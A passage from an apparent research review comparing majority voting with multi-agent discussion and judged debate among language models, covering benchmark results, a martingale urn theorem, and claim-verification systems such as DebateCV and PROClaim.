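The seven benchmarks consist of 100 random sums, 300 school maths problems from GSM8K, 272 medical exam questions, 126 logic questions, and three sets of 300 questions, one on completing a passage, one on common sense and one on choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Choi and colleagues tried three forms of discussion, in which each agent read all the others' answers, each agent read only some of them, or a central agent merged the answers into a new one. They ran each form for two, three and five rounds, for nine variants in total.

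| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five agents before discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after the best variant of discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote after the worst variant of discussion | 65.5% | 56.7% |

Discussion lost to voting even though picking the best of nine variants after seeing the scores favours discussion. Both of the best variants ran for two rounds, so they took 15 calls per question, while the vote took five.

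For Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from arithmetic. The vote got 99% of the random sums right, against 76% for the best discussion variant, and 94.0% against 88.7% on GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, discussion matched or beat the vote, averaging 70.3% against 69.1%, but its leads were only two to eight questions. For Llama, the vote beat the best discussion variant on six of the seven benchmarks. The exception was choosing between chatbot replies, where both scored near 50%, about the same as guessing. Judging a claim against an abstract is more like answering the medical questions than doing sums, so Qwen's average probably overstates the advantage of voting for that task.

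With stronger models, the gap between voting and discussion almost closed. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% by vote and 94.0% with the best variant of discussion. On all four benchmarks that Choi and colleagues gave them, three GPT-4 agents scored within about one percentage point of their initial vote after two rounds of discussion.

The method of extracting answers had a larger effect than any of this. Earlier studies used a program to pick the final answer out of each agent's text, and the program sometimes missed correct answers. With one such program, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.3% on GSM8K after discussion and 67.0% by vote. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to write their final answer in a fixed format, voting scored higher, with 94.0% against 88.7% after discussion. Some early reports of gains from discussion may therefore come from agents learning to write answers that the program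 could read.

### The martingale theorem

Choi and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why discussion adds so little. An agent's belief is like an urn with three red balls for the right answer and two blue balls for a wrong one. To answer a question, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back, so it is right 60% of the time. When it reads another agent's answer, it adds a ball of the matching colour.

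Suppose the agent reads one answer from a colleague with an identical urn. With probability 0.6 the answer is right, and the agent's urn then holds four red balls out of six, or 66.7%. With probability 0.4 the answer is wrong, and the urn then holds three red balls out of six, or 50%. The average share of red balls is 0.6 × 66.7% + 0.4 × 50% = 60%, the same as before the agent read the answer.

The numbers don't matter. If *a* of the *n* balls are red and the agent reads *m* answers, it can expect *ma*/*n* of them to be right. The expected share of red balls afterwards is

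(*a* + *ma*/*n*) / (*n* + *m*) = *a*/*n*.

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Individual agents may become more or less accurate during a discussion, but in this model the gains and losses cancel on average, however many rounds the discussion lasts.

The theorem is about single agents, and discussion can make the majority vote slightly less accurate. If five agents with the original urn vote without discussion, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If each agent then reads all five answers, including its own, and votes again, each is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 66.7% of the time. All five have added the same balls, so an unlucky first round shifts them all toward the wrong answer, and a second vote can't average out that shared error.

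The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If right answers came with better arguments, and each therefore added two red balls, reading one answer would raise the agent's expected accuracy from 60% to 62.9%. If wrong answers were more persuasive and each added two blue balls, it would fall to 57.1%. Similarly, confidence helps a discussion only if the agents who sound sure are more often right. The theorem thus leaves out what discussion is supposed to contribute, and experiments are needed to show whether real agents behave like the urn.

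The proof also requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Copies of one model that all read one another meet this condition, but agents in a ring, each reading only its two neighbours, may not meet it. If the agents are different models, only the group's average belief stays constant, and this requires that all the agents read one another and that each urn start with the same number of balls.

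Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the five agents' average accuracy over five rounds, and found that it barely changed. But their tracking starts with the first round of discussion, so it leaves out any earlier change from the accuracy of a single agent. On the random sums, Qwen fell from 81% when answering alone to 54% after the first exchange, and on GSM8K it fell from 87% to 77%. Llama lost eight to ten points on the same two benchmarks. On the other five, both models' accuracy changed by about six points at most, and sometimes rose. The urn model therefore describes most of the data reasonably well, but it does not explain the drop in arithmetic accuracy that gave voting its largest lead.

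### Tilting the discussion towards right answers

Discussion would no longer be neutral if agents were less likely to abandon right answers than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested this by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was right. Qwen's average accuracy then reached as much as 83.6%, compared with 76.9% for voting. The rule can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answer, but the result shows that at least one agent often found the right answer and later gave it up or was outvoted.

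Two practical substitutes treat the majority's answer as if it were correct. Under one rule, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority's in the previous round. Under the other, an agent adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. Both raised the average for two rounds of discussion from about 73% to 76.3%, still slightly below the initial vote. They seem to work mainly by preserving that vote's result.

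Discussion scored higher than the vote on medical questions when the agents had different personas, such as doctor, psychologist and mathematician. It scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. The personas had also raised the vote's score, from 79.4% to 82.4%. On GSM8K, discussion scored lower than the vote even with personas. Its best variant scored 89.0%, against 93.7% for the vote.

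### When the task is to judge someone else's answer

*SLMJury* tested 16 models of up to 14 billion parameters as evaluators. Each model received a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. Each made 64,824 of these decisions, and the best single model, Phi-4, was right on 89.55% of them. The researchers then formed all ten possible panels of three from the five best models and took each panel's majority vote. The best panel was right on 89.61%, about 39 more decisions than Phi-4, and the worst was right on 88.82%.

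The researchers attribute the tiny gain to mistakes that the top models share, which fits the error correlations described in the previous section. Faulty labels may be another reason. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark, six of the stronger models all scored between 79.2% and 79.8% when they could reason at length, even though they were given the answer key. A program had produced the labels by extracting the student's final answer, and it marked a solution as wrong whenever the extraction failed. An evaluator that correctly accepts such a solution is therefore scored as wrong, and voting cannot correct this.

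For group discussion, three agents gave separate verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds, until all agreed or the majority decided. In all seven settings with the standard token limit, the group scored below its strongest member working alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy. The best group of three different models reached 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member. When the three Qwen3-4B agents started out divided, incorrect arguments persuaded an agent to abandon the right verdict in 35–40% of cases.

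*SLMJury* does not compare voting with discussion directly, because no voting panel had the same members as a discussion group. A group with two weak members might also have done worse than its strongest member if it had voted. The result for three copies of one model is more informative because those agents started with roughly equal ability, although not all of them answered with the same degree of randomness as the single copy.

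The reference answer also makes this task much easier than weighing evidence. It is like giving evaluators the expert's label for the drug claim in the first section and asking whether a student's verdict matches it. Agents who disagree about whether the two match have little to discuss and no evidence to point out to each other.

### Results in favour of discussion

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that discussion beats voting, mostly on benchmarks for judging answers. Seven copies of one model answer separately, then read the discussion so far and answer again until all seven agree or ten rounds have passed. If they still disagree after ten rounds, the majority decides. Despite the word "debate" in the title, the copies are not assigned sides to argue.

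Gemini-2.0-Flash scored higher with discussion than with voting on all six benchmarks. Its largest gain was on LLMBar, where a model must pick the reply that better follows an instruction. Its accuracy there was 77.8% with voting and 81.8% after discussion. The other models had mixed results. On the BIG-Bench reasoning tasks, Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 81.8% to 74.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 76.6% to 72.2%. Across all 22 model-benchmark pairs, discussion scored higher in 15, lower in six and the same in one, and the average gain was 0.3 percentage points. Most of the differences are smaller than the uncertainty that Hu, Tan and colleagues report for the individual scores.

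Ten rounds of discussion among seven agents can take 77 calls, while a vote takes seven. To save calls, Hu, Tan and colleagues stop the discussion when the distribution of correct verdicts across the panel has barely changed for two rounds in a row. This happened after two to eight rounds, and stopping there lowered accuracy by at most about one point. But applying the rule requires knowing how many agents are right in each round, which a panel judging new claims wouldn't know. A designer would have to choose the number of rounds beforehand, using claims with known labels.

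By the second round, the seven agents on a panel were usually either all correct or all wrong. Unanimity after discussion is therefore poor evidence that a verdict is right. This pattern also explains how discussion can make every panel look more certain while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged.

Hu, Tan and colleagues also prove that discussion is more accurate than the initial vote if at least one agent starts with reasoning that fits the correct understanding of the question better than any incorrect one. Their theorem appears to contradict the one by Choi and colleagues because the two assume different kinds of agent. Hu, Tan and colleagues' agents weigh what others write by how well it fits each possible understanding, whereas the agents in the urn model only count answers. The experiments suggest that real models lie somewhere in between. Llama's loss of nearly eight points on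 BIG-Bench is hard to reconcile with the assumptions of Hu, Tan and colleagues' theorem.

### How the discussion ends

Kaesberg and colleagues also report that voting does better than consensus on some tasks and worse on others, but their agents voted after a discussion. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each with an expert persona, discussed a question and then either voted or kept talking until enough of them agreed. Voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher on three reasoning benchmarks, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on three knowledge benchmarks.

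The 13.2 points are an average of 26.4 on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps of inference, so advice to vote on reasoning tasks depends on the first two benchmarks. The voting groups also talked for longer. They had to complete three rounds before voting and averaged 3.38, while groups seeking consensus could stop as soon as they agreed and averaged 1.42. In a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall slightly as the rounds before the vote increased from one to ten, and to rise slightly with more agents.

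Of the six benchmarks, SQuAD 2.0, which tests reading comprehension, most resembles claim verification. Each question comes with a passage that may not contain the answer, much as an abstract may lack the evidence to settle a claim. Voting scored higher than consensus when the passage contained the answer, but consensus scored higher when it didn't, and unanimity scored highest. Requiring unanimity may make it harder for the group to settle on an answer that the passage doesn't support. If so, the rule would be attractive where accepting a false claim is especially harmful.

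### Keeping the answers different

Agents in a discussion often converge on the first speaker's proposal. Kaesberg and colleagues noticed that their agents mostly refined the first answer instead of offering their own, so they tested several remedies on StrategyQA. Two of these made the discussion more like an independent vote. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points when every agent drafted an answer before reading anyone else's, and by 7.4 points when the agents also stopped conversing and saw only the solutions from the previous round.

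The experiments also measured how similar the agents' final answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The more successful of the two remedies lowered average similarity from 0.888 to 0.845. A prompt telling agents to be critical of earlier answers lowered it to 0.843, but accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. Different answers seem to help much more when agents have worked separately than when a prompt tells them to disagree. Letting agents share their reasoning but not their conclusions made the answers more alike and reduced accuracy by 6.4 points.

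Adding a final check did not help either. Kaesberg and colleagues showed agents a finished answer and let them replace it. The agents objected to 75% of deliberately wrong answers and 99% of irrelevant ones, so they could recognise bad work. But when they challenged answers from real discussions, their replacements were no better on the two knowledge benchmarks and slightly worse on the two reasoning benchmarks. Parmar and colleagues' critic, described in the previous section, did better at finding faulty table cells, where it could consult the data.

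### Discussing only the questions that split the vote

If discussion corrects some answers and spoils others, a designer might reserve it for questions where the vote looks unreliable. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tested this with two models of about eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3, on 150 questions from GSM8K and 300 from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several supplied passages.

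The vote and the discussion could each generate at most 960 tokens per question. The vote used three separate answers. In the discussion, two agents with no assigned sides answered, criticised each other and made closing statements, and a moderator then gave the final answer, for a total of seven calls. Despite the equal limits, Llama typically generated 26 tokens for a vote and 518 for a discussion on MuSiQue, so some of the discussion's success may come from generating more text.

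On MuSiQue, discussion was more accurate than voting for Llama (43.7% against 40.3%) but less accurate for Ministral (47.0% against 49.0%). On GSM8K, Llama did far worse with discussion (60.7%) than with voting (83.3%). Choosing the better procedure for each MuSiQue question would have raised accuracy to 56.0% with Llama and 58.0% with Ministral. These figures exaggerate what a real selection rule could gain, because part of the difference between the procedures is luck, and even two votes by the same model would get different questions right.

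The selection rule that Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi tested sends a question to discussion if all three voters give different answers, and otherwise lets the vote stand. They measure disagreement by *entropy*, which is 0 when the voters agree, 0.92 for a two-to-one split and 1.58 when all three differ. The table shows what happened when every MuSiQue question went to discussion. Its denominators follow from the accuracy figures they report for each group.

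| Model | Initial vote | Questions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Unanimous | 127 | 17 of 61 (28%) | 18 of 66 (27%) | −1 |
| Llama | Two to one | 99 | 14 of 56 (25%) | 17 of 43 (40%) | −3 |
| Llama | All different | 74 | 16 of 62 (26%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | +14 |
| Ministral | Unanimous | 98 | 5 of 26 (19%) | 8 of 72 (11%) | −3 |
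| Ministral | Two to one | 109 | 8 of 52 (15%) | 16 of 57 (28%) | −8 |
| Ministral | All different | 93 | 14 of 75 (19%) | 9 of 18 (50%) | +5 |

Discussion corrected about a quarter of Llama's wrong answers and 15% to 19% of Ministral's, however much the voters had disagreed. Disagreement is therefore a poor predictor of whether discussion will fix a given mistake. It mainly identifies questions on which the vote is usually wrong, so discussion has few right answers to overturn. Ministral's discussions overturned right answers at the highest rate, 50%, when all three voters differed, but the vote had been right on only 18 of those questions.

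This also limits what any rule based on disagreement can achieve. Of the 47 Llama answers that discussion corrected, 31 (66%) came from questions with a unanimous or two-to-one vote, but on those same questions discussion also made 35 correct answers wrong. The paper's abstract describes all 31 as unanimous, but only 17 were. A unanimous vote for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer, so the rule never sends it to discussion.

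Sending only the three-way splits to discussion gave Llama 45.0% and Ministral 50.7%. These scores are 1.3 and 1.7 points higher than each model's better result from either voting on every question or discussing every question, but neither gain is statistically significant. Compared with voting on every question, Llama gained 4.7 points. Three-way splits would be rarer for scientific claims with three possible verdicts, because one evaluator would have to answer "supported", one "refuted" and one "not enough evidence".

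Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi also tried to identify the unanimous mistakes. They showed Llama each of its 127 unanimous answers, asked for one reason why it might be wrong, and let the model keep or change it. It changed all 127, including the 66 that were right. The model may change its answer whenever it is challenged, or the prompt may have invited a change. A prompt asking why the answer might be right could have distinguished these explanations, but they did not try one.

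### Overruling the majority after a discussion

He and colleagues look for useful signals in the discussion. Their three agents, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, first answer separately, then discuss every question for two rounds and vote. If the vote splits two to one, a classifier decides whether to adopt the minority's answer. The classifier is a conventional statistical model that uses 22 features of the discussion, such as whether the minority held its position throughout, whether it introduced new arguments and how often agents endorsed each side. Eight of the features come from GPT-4o, which rates the quality of the arguments.

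The vote split on 686 of the 1,754 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those. The classifier overruled the majority on 48 questions, 39 times correctly, which raised overall accuracy from 74.3% to 76.0%. He and colleagues also let GPT-4o read the full discussions and decide the split questions itself. It overruled the majority correctly 70 times and incorrectly 94 times, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

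The majority was right on 511 of the split questions, so overruling it improves accuracy only if the share of wrong verdicts corrected is more than 2.9 times the share of right verdicts overturned. GPT-4o corrected 40% of the wrong verdicts and overturned 18% of the right ones, a ratio of 2.2. The classifier improved accuracy by leaving most majority verdicts in place. It corrected only 22% of the wrong ones but overturned less than 2% of the right ones, a ratio of about 13.

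Most of the classifier's useful information came from how the agents behaved. Without GPT-4o's ratings, it still gained 1.43 of its 1.71 points. The most informative features were counts of how often agents had endorsed the minority's and the majority's reasoning, which are lost if a system stores only the final votes.

The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues chose how cautious the classifier should be on each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. With a single setting for all benchmarks, also chosen with hindsight, the gain was 1.08 points. GSM8K supplied 11 of the 39 correct reversals, and an arithmetic error is easier for a minority to point out than a doubtful reading of a medical trial. The classifier also learns from questions with known answers, so using it on scientific claims would first require a few hundred labelled disputes.

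### Opposed roles, separate judges and supplied evidence

None of these experiments assigns agents to opposite sides of a question, as a judged debate does, and few use a separate agent to decide the answer. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi used a moderator and He and colleagues used a GPT-4o judge, but the moderator and the judge both read discussions among agents that were free to agree.

Few of the benchmarks also supply evidence. MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0 come with passages, but most of the others test what a model knows or can work out. An agent that correctly remembers a medical fact has nothing to show four others that remember it differently, so voting may be the best the group can do. When all five have the same abstract, an agent that notices the trial recorded no deaths can ask the other four to find a sentence that reports one. An answer that can be checked this way should carry more weight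 than a single ball in the urn model.

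## Experiments on scientific claims with the evidence supplied

The experiments only partly support the expectation that discussion and debate correct more mistakes when every agent can check the arguments against the same abstract than when the questions are about remembered facts. In the most direct comparison, three copies of a model voting independently were more accurate than a judged debate with the same model. Debate became more accurate than voting only after the researchers trained the judge.

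### Three roles reading the same evidence

Ji built a panel from three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, each with different instructions. The skeptic looks for contradictions and unsupported parts of a claim. The advocate accepts paraphrase and direct inference as support. The domain expert checks that the evidence covers every entity, quantity and relation in the claim. Each agent first gives a verdict alone, then reads the others' arguments and answers again.

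The panel judged 1,950 examples from six datasets, and the evidence supported half of the examples in each dataset. VitaminC and WiCE contain claims about Wikipedia topics. The "Composed" dataset joins four WiCE claims into one, which counts as supported only if all four are. RAGTruth and HaluEval test whether text written by a language model goes beyond its source, and SciFact supplies the scientific claims. Ji ran every example six times, once for each order in which the agents could speak, and compared the panel with a single verdict from GPT-5 mini.

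| Dataset | Examples | Single GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.5 panel | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 250 | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 |
| Composed | 200 | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 |
| RAGTruth | 500 | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 |
| HaluEval | 250 | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 |
| WiCE | 500 | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 |
| SciFact | 250 | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 |

The differences on VitaminC, Composed and SciFact are statistically reliable, but they don't show what the discussion contributed, because the single evaluator was a different model. Ji calls this mismatch the study's largest limitation. For example, the discussion lowered the VitaminC score if GPT-5.5 Chat alone would have scored 90%, but raised it if GPT-5.5 Chat alone would have scored 80%. The choice of single evaluator can also reverse the result. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single evaluator, the panel reportedly scored 1.3 points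 lower than that model on VitaminC and 2.3 points lower on WiCE and RAGTruth.

Ji does not report how accurate the majority of the panel's first-round verdicts was. The three agents give these verdicts before reading each other's answers, so the majority is an independent vote with the same model and evidence as the debate, at half the number of calls. Comparing the two could have shown whether the debate improved accuracy.

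In one smaller test that kept the model fixed, agents did better with discussion. On WiCE, they scored 83.6% when they could read the previous round and 78.8% when that history was hidden. The 4.8-point gain may partly reflect variation between runs, because this is a single comparison on one dataset and even the best speaking order in the main experiment reached only 82.4% on WiCE.

### New evidence or a different threshold

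A discussion can improve verdicts by revealing something the agents had missed. It can also just make the panel stricter or more lenient, which Ji calls *recalibration*. On RAGTruth, the panel was stricter than GPT-5 mini. It rejected 10.7 percentage points more of the unsupported examples and accepted 6.7 points fewer of the supported ones. Recalibration raises accuracy when the evaluator was too lenient or too strict to begin with, and lowers it otherwise.

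The results on the other datasets don't all fit this account. On VitaminC, the panel accepted 76.4% of the supported claims, compared with 58.4% for GPT-5 mini, and made almost no more false acceptances. That looks more like better reading than a lower standard, and the stronger model may explain it. On Composed, both systems rejected nearly everything. The panel accepted 3.8% of the supported examples and GPT-5 mini 0.2%, so both scored about 50%, the same as an evaluator that always rejects.

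On SciFact, the panel did worse than GPT-5 mini on both supported and unsupported claims. It accepted 62.9% of the supported claims, compared with 70.0% for GPT-5 mini, and its correct rejections were 1.7 points lower. If the panel had only been stricter or more lenient, one of these figures would have risen. Abstentions could explain why both fell, because Ji counts them as errors on either kind of claim. The panel's accuracy and recall imply that it wrongly accepted at most about 9% of the unsupported claims but missed 37% of the supported ones, so a researcher who used such a panel to screen findings for follow-up would lose more than a third of the good ones.

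The second round contained little new material. Ji converted about 61,000 second-round arguments into embeddings, numerical representations of meaning, and measured how far each was from everything in the first round. The median distance was 0.068, where 0 means a repetition. The arguments were closer to what the other agents had written (0.088) than to the agent's own earlier argument (0.145), so agents seem to have mostly taken up one another's points. But embeddings can miss small differences that matter. "The trial recorded deaths" and "the trial recorded no deaths" have similar embeddings, although they lead to opposite verdicts on the drug claim. The short distances show that the agents stayed on the same points, but a small correction could still have changed a verdict.

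The agents' confidence was of little use either. After the discussion, it correlated 0.69 with their earlier confidence but only 0.10 with whether they were right. Verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those between 0.6 and 0.7. Weighting these agents' votes by confidence would therefore not have helped much.

Speaking order mattered most on SciFact. Accuracy there ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% across the six orders, a difference of 20 claims out of 250, while on the other datasets it varied by 1.6 to 4.0 points. The panel tended to reject claims when the skeptic spoke first and to accept them when the advocate did. Under the best order it nearly matched GPT-5 mini's 81.3%, so much of the loss on SciFact depends on an arbitrary design choice. An independent vote avoids this problem because it has no speaking order.

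### Why the majority outvoted the skeptic

The three roles were meant to make the agents err on different claims. To check how well this worked, Ji measured the error correlation between each pair of roles.

| Dataset | Skeptic and advocate | Skeptic and domain expert | Advocate and domain expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| WiCE | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| VitaminC | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
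| RAGTruth | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| HaluEval | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Composed | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

On SciFact and WiCE, the advocate and the domain expert voted almost identically, so only the skeptic added much diversity. But the voting rule gave the skeptic little influence. When the other two agents both accepted a claim, the skeptic's objection had no effect. Its veto applies only when no two agents agree, which can happen only if an agent declines to choose between "grounded" and "not grounded".

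A stronger veto would not necessarily have improved the verdicts. The panel already rejected too many supported SciFact claims, and a stronger veto could only have added to those rejections. A low error correlation means that the skeptic was wrong about different claims from the other roles, but it may also have been wrong more often. Designing a better rule would require measuring each role's accuracy separately on supported and unsupported claims.

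Ji also tested whether better instructions would help. An automatic optimiser used the panel's failures to rewrite the agents' prompts, and Ji tried seven of the rewritten versions on 120 new examples. The best version raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%. It gave the right verdict on seven examples where the original panel had abstained, and it got nothing wrong that the original had got right. Its prompt told the skeptic to reject a claim that lacked support instead of abstaining, and not to reject valid paraphrases. The best of seven versions will often look good by luck, and after correcting for this the gain is not statistically significant. However, a second set of 120 examples showed a similar gain of five points.

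The panel was wrong on the same 49 of the 120 examples under every version of the prompts, and in 40 of these it rejected a claim that the evidence supported. No rewritten version solved an example that the best one had missed, so a vote among the versions could not have done better than that one. For this panel, Ji suggests using different models, giving agents different evidence or changing the voting rule.

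### Judged debate against a three-agent vote

No study in this section compares a judged debate with an independent vote using the same model, evidence and number of calls. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its system, DebateCV, judges 500 claims from fact-checking organisations, mostly about politics and public affairs, so the results may not carry over to science. It chooses among four verdicts, with "conflicting evidence" separate from "not enough evidence".

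Two debaters receive the claim and the same evidence. The affirmative debater argues that the claim is true, and the negative debater replies. A moderator, which can also read the evidence, then summarises the round and either gives a verdict or asks for another round, up to three in total. For comparison, He, Li and colleagues had three agents judge the same evidence independently and took the majority verdict. They repeated the tests with evidence collected by people and by two automatic search systems, HerO and InFact. HerO also includes a single evaluator trained on fact-checking data. The debaters in the table are all GPT-4o-mini.

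| Procedure | Model giving the verdict | Human-collected evidence | HerO search | InFact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single evaluator | GPT-4o-mini | 80.8% | 62.8% | 65.8% |
| Vote of three | GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 63.8% | 66.2% |
| Debate, untrained moderator | GPT-4o-mini | 74.6% | 54.8% | 61.2% |
| Vote of three | GPT-4o | 81.8% | 64.4% | 67.2% |
| Debate, untrained moderator | GPT-4o | 78.8% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
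| Trained single evaluator (HerO) | Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4% | 70.2% | 67.8% |
| Debate, trained moderator | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.4% | 72.8% | 73.6% |

With GPT-4o-mini in every role, the vote beat the debate by 5.0 to 9.0 percentage points, and even a single evaluator did better than the debate. Each debate round takes three model calls, about as many as the whole vote, so the debate was at no disadvantage in calls. With GPT-4o as moderator and GPT-4o-mini still as the debaters, the debate trailed the vote by at most 3.0 points, and it led by 1.0 with HerO's evidence. The moderator's ability seems to matter a great deal. By contrast, replacing the debaters with two other small models changed the trained system's accuracy by no more than one point.

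To train the moderator, He, Li and colleagues ran debates on 3,068 further claims with known labels. The untrained moderator gave the wrong verdict on 936 of them. For each of these, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of how the right verdict follows from the debate. The researchers then fine-tuned the moderator on both the verdicts it had originally got right and the corrected ones. With HerO's evidence, a Llama moderator trained on both scored 72.8%, compared with 70.8% for one trained only on the corrected verdicts and 63.0% for one trained only on the verdicts it had originally got right.

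The trained debate beat HerO's trained evaluator by 2.6 to 5.8 points with Llama models of the same size. This is good evidence that debate can help a judge trained to use it. It does not show that debate beats voting, because the comparison included no panel of trained evaluators. Voting added at most 1.4 points to any of the untrained evaluators, so a vote among three copies of HerO's evaluator would probably not have matched the debate, unless training had also made their errors more varied.

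In one debate, the claim was that New Zealand's Abortion Act does not require medical care for a baby born alive after an abortion. Both single evaluators accepted the claim because parliament had rejected amendments that would have added such a duty. But the negative debater found that the Act already contained the duty, and the moderator correctly refuted the claim.

Debate also produced better explanations. He, Li and colleagues recruited 36 people with postgraduate training in journalism or communications to rate explanations for 50 claims that both trained systems had judged correctly. For use of evidence, the raters gave DebateCV an average of 3.67 out of 5 and HerO an average of 2.60. The researchers did not test how useful readers would find the three separate explanations that a vote of three returns.

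### A courtroom that searches for evidence

Debaters can contribute more when they can search for new evidence. *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROClaim, a system that lets them do this, and tests it on 120 claims about COVID-19. PROClaim first splits each claim into separate premises and searches a collection of medical abstracts for each one. A model rates every abstract from 0 to 1 for relevance and for credibility, and the system admits an abstract if the product of its two ratings exceeds 0.5.

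PROClaim then has a plaintiff argue for the claim and a defence counsel argue against it. In each round, each side names a gap in its evidence and searches for abstracts to fill it. Either side can also call an expert witness, which is another model with a specialist's instructions. After arguing, each side assesses its own performance, and a critic scores both. The debate lasts at most ten rounds, and then the two sides swap roles and repeat it. Finally, three judges, each a different model, read the complete record and vote independently.

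| System | Accuracy | Claims correct out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Single call to GPT-5-mini with retrieved evidence | 85.8% | 103 |
| PROClaim | 81.7% | 98 |
| PROClaim without self-assessment | 80.8% | 97 |
| Single call to DeepSeek-v3.2 with retrieved evidence | 80.0% | 96 |
| PROClaim with one judge | 78.3% | 94 |
| PROClaim without the role swap | 77.5% | 93 |
| PROClaim without searches during the debate | 74.2% | 89 |
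| Plain debate with two agents and one judge | 71.7% | 86 |

The ten-point gain over plain debate that Chowdhury and colleagues emphasise reflects both a different procedure and far more evidence. PROClaim had an average of 67.5 pieces of evidence per claim, while plain debate had at most about a dozen. A single call to GPT-5-mini, the model that plays the plaintiff in PROClaim's courtroom, was more accurate than the full PROClaim system.

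Chowdhury and colleagues defend the courtroom by arguing that its record can be audited and that unstable scores during a debate are a warning sign of a wrong verdict. They also point out that at least one of PROClaim's three runs was right on 95.8% of the claims. But picking the right run each time would require already knowing the answer. At least one of three separate calls to GPT-5-mini would also be right more often than a single call, so comparing the 95.8% with 85.8% is uneven.

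The ablations suggest that searching contributes most, since removing it lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. However, the version without searches also limited debates to three rounds and had no early stopping, so searching may not account for the whole loss. Accuracy also ranged from 79.0% to 95.0% across PROClaim's three runs, a larger difference than removing any component made.

Removing the searches increased agreement among the three judges, with Cohen's kappa rising from 0.47 to 0.60, but made their verdicts less accurate. With less evidence in the record, the judges had fewer reasons, good or bad, to disagree. This matters for voting because the judges' greater agreement did not mean that their verdicts were more reliable.

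PROClaim used about 211,000 tokens per claim, roughly eleven times as many as plain debate. Chowdhury and colleagues did not test an independent vote with the same token budget, or one in which every evaluator reads all the evidence the debaters found. The second test would show whether the arguments themselves improve the verdict or whether debate helps mainly by finding abstracts.

### Retreating to "not enough evidence"

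A judge that hears a plausible case for each side may conclude that the question is open. In DebateCV, an untrained Llama moderator answered "not enough evidence" for 25.0% of the claims that had a different label, and training reduced this to 0.4%. The untrained moderator was right on 69% of the claims it settled in the first round, but only 38% of those it settled in the second and 31% in the third. Harder claims probably led to longer debates, which would explain part of the decline.

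The trained moderator rarely gave this verdict by mistake (0.4%), but that figure doesn't measure how often it recognised claims that really did lack evidence. This matters for science, since 37% of the claims in SciFact have this label. A moderator that has learned to be decisive might accept the drug claim because lower blood pressure makes fewer deaths plausible.

Chowdhury and colleagues score without a middle verdict. They leave out all claims without enough evidence and count an "inconclusive" verdict as "supported", on the courtroom principle that a claim stands until someone refutes it. PROClaim's judges tended to be too cautious about supported claims, so this rule counts some of their "inconclusive" verdicts as correct. It never lowers the score by accepting a claim that lacks evidence, because the test contains none. If the judges were given only the abstract from the drug example,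 they could correctly answer "inconclusive" and the system would still record the claim as supported.

*Propose, Critique, Falsify* (2026) shows that the same procedure can push different models in opposite directions. It benchmarks pipelines in which several agents propose scientific claims, criticise them and try to disprove them, with the aim of lowering the false discovery rate. The tests cover five models on biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and judgements of scientific novelty. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious in the pipeline and answered "uncertain" instead of risking a mistake. The false discovery rate was undefined in many conditions, as happens when a pipeline accepts no claims and the denominator is zero.

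GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. An evaluator that accepts every claim has a false discovery rate equal to the share of unsupported claims in the test, so about three quarters of the claims in that test must have been unsupported. On SciFact, where 61% of the claims are refuted or lack evidence, accepting every claim would give a rate of 0.61. Reports of a false discovery rate also need to give the share of supported claims that the pipeline accepts, because a pipeline that always answers "uncertain" makes no false discoveries.

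In *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, asking a model to repeatedly refine its own answers raised the false discovery rate for every model. A designer who adds a critic or a skeptic to make a system stricter would have to check the effect on the particular model in use.

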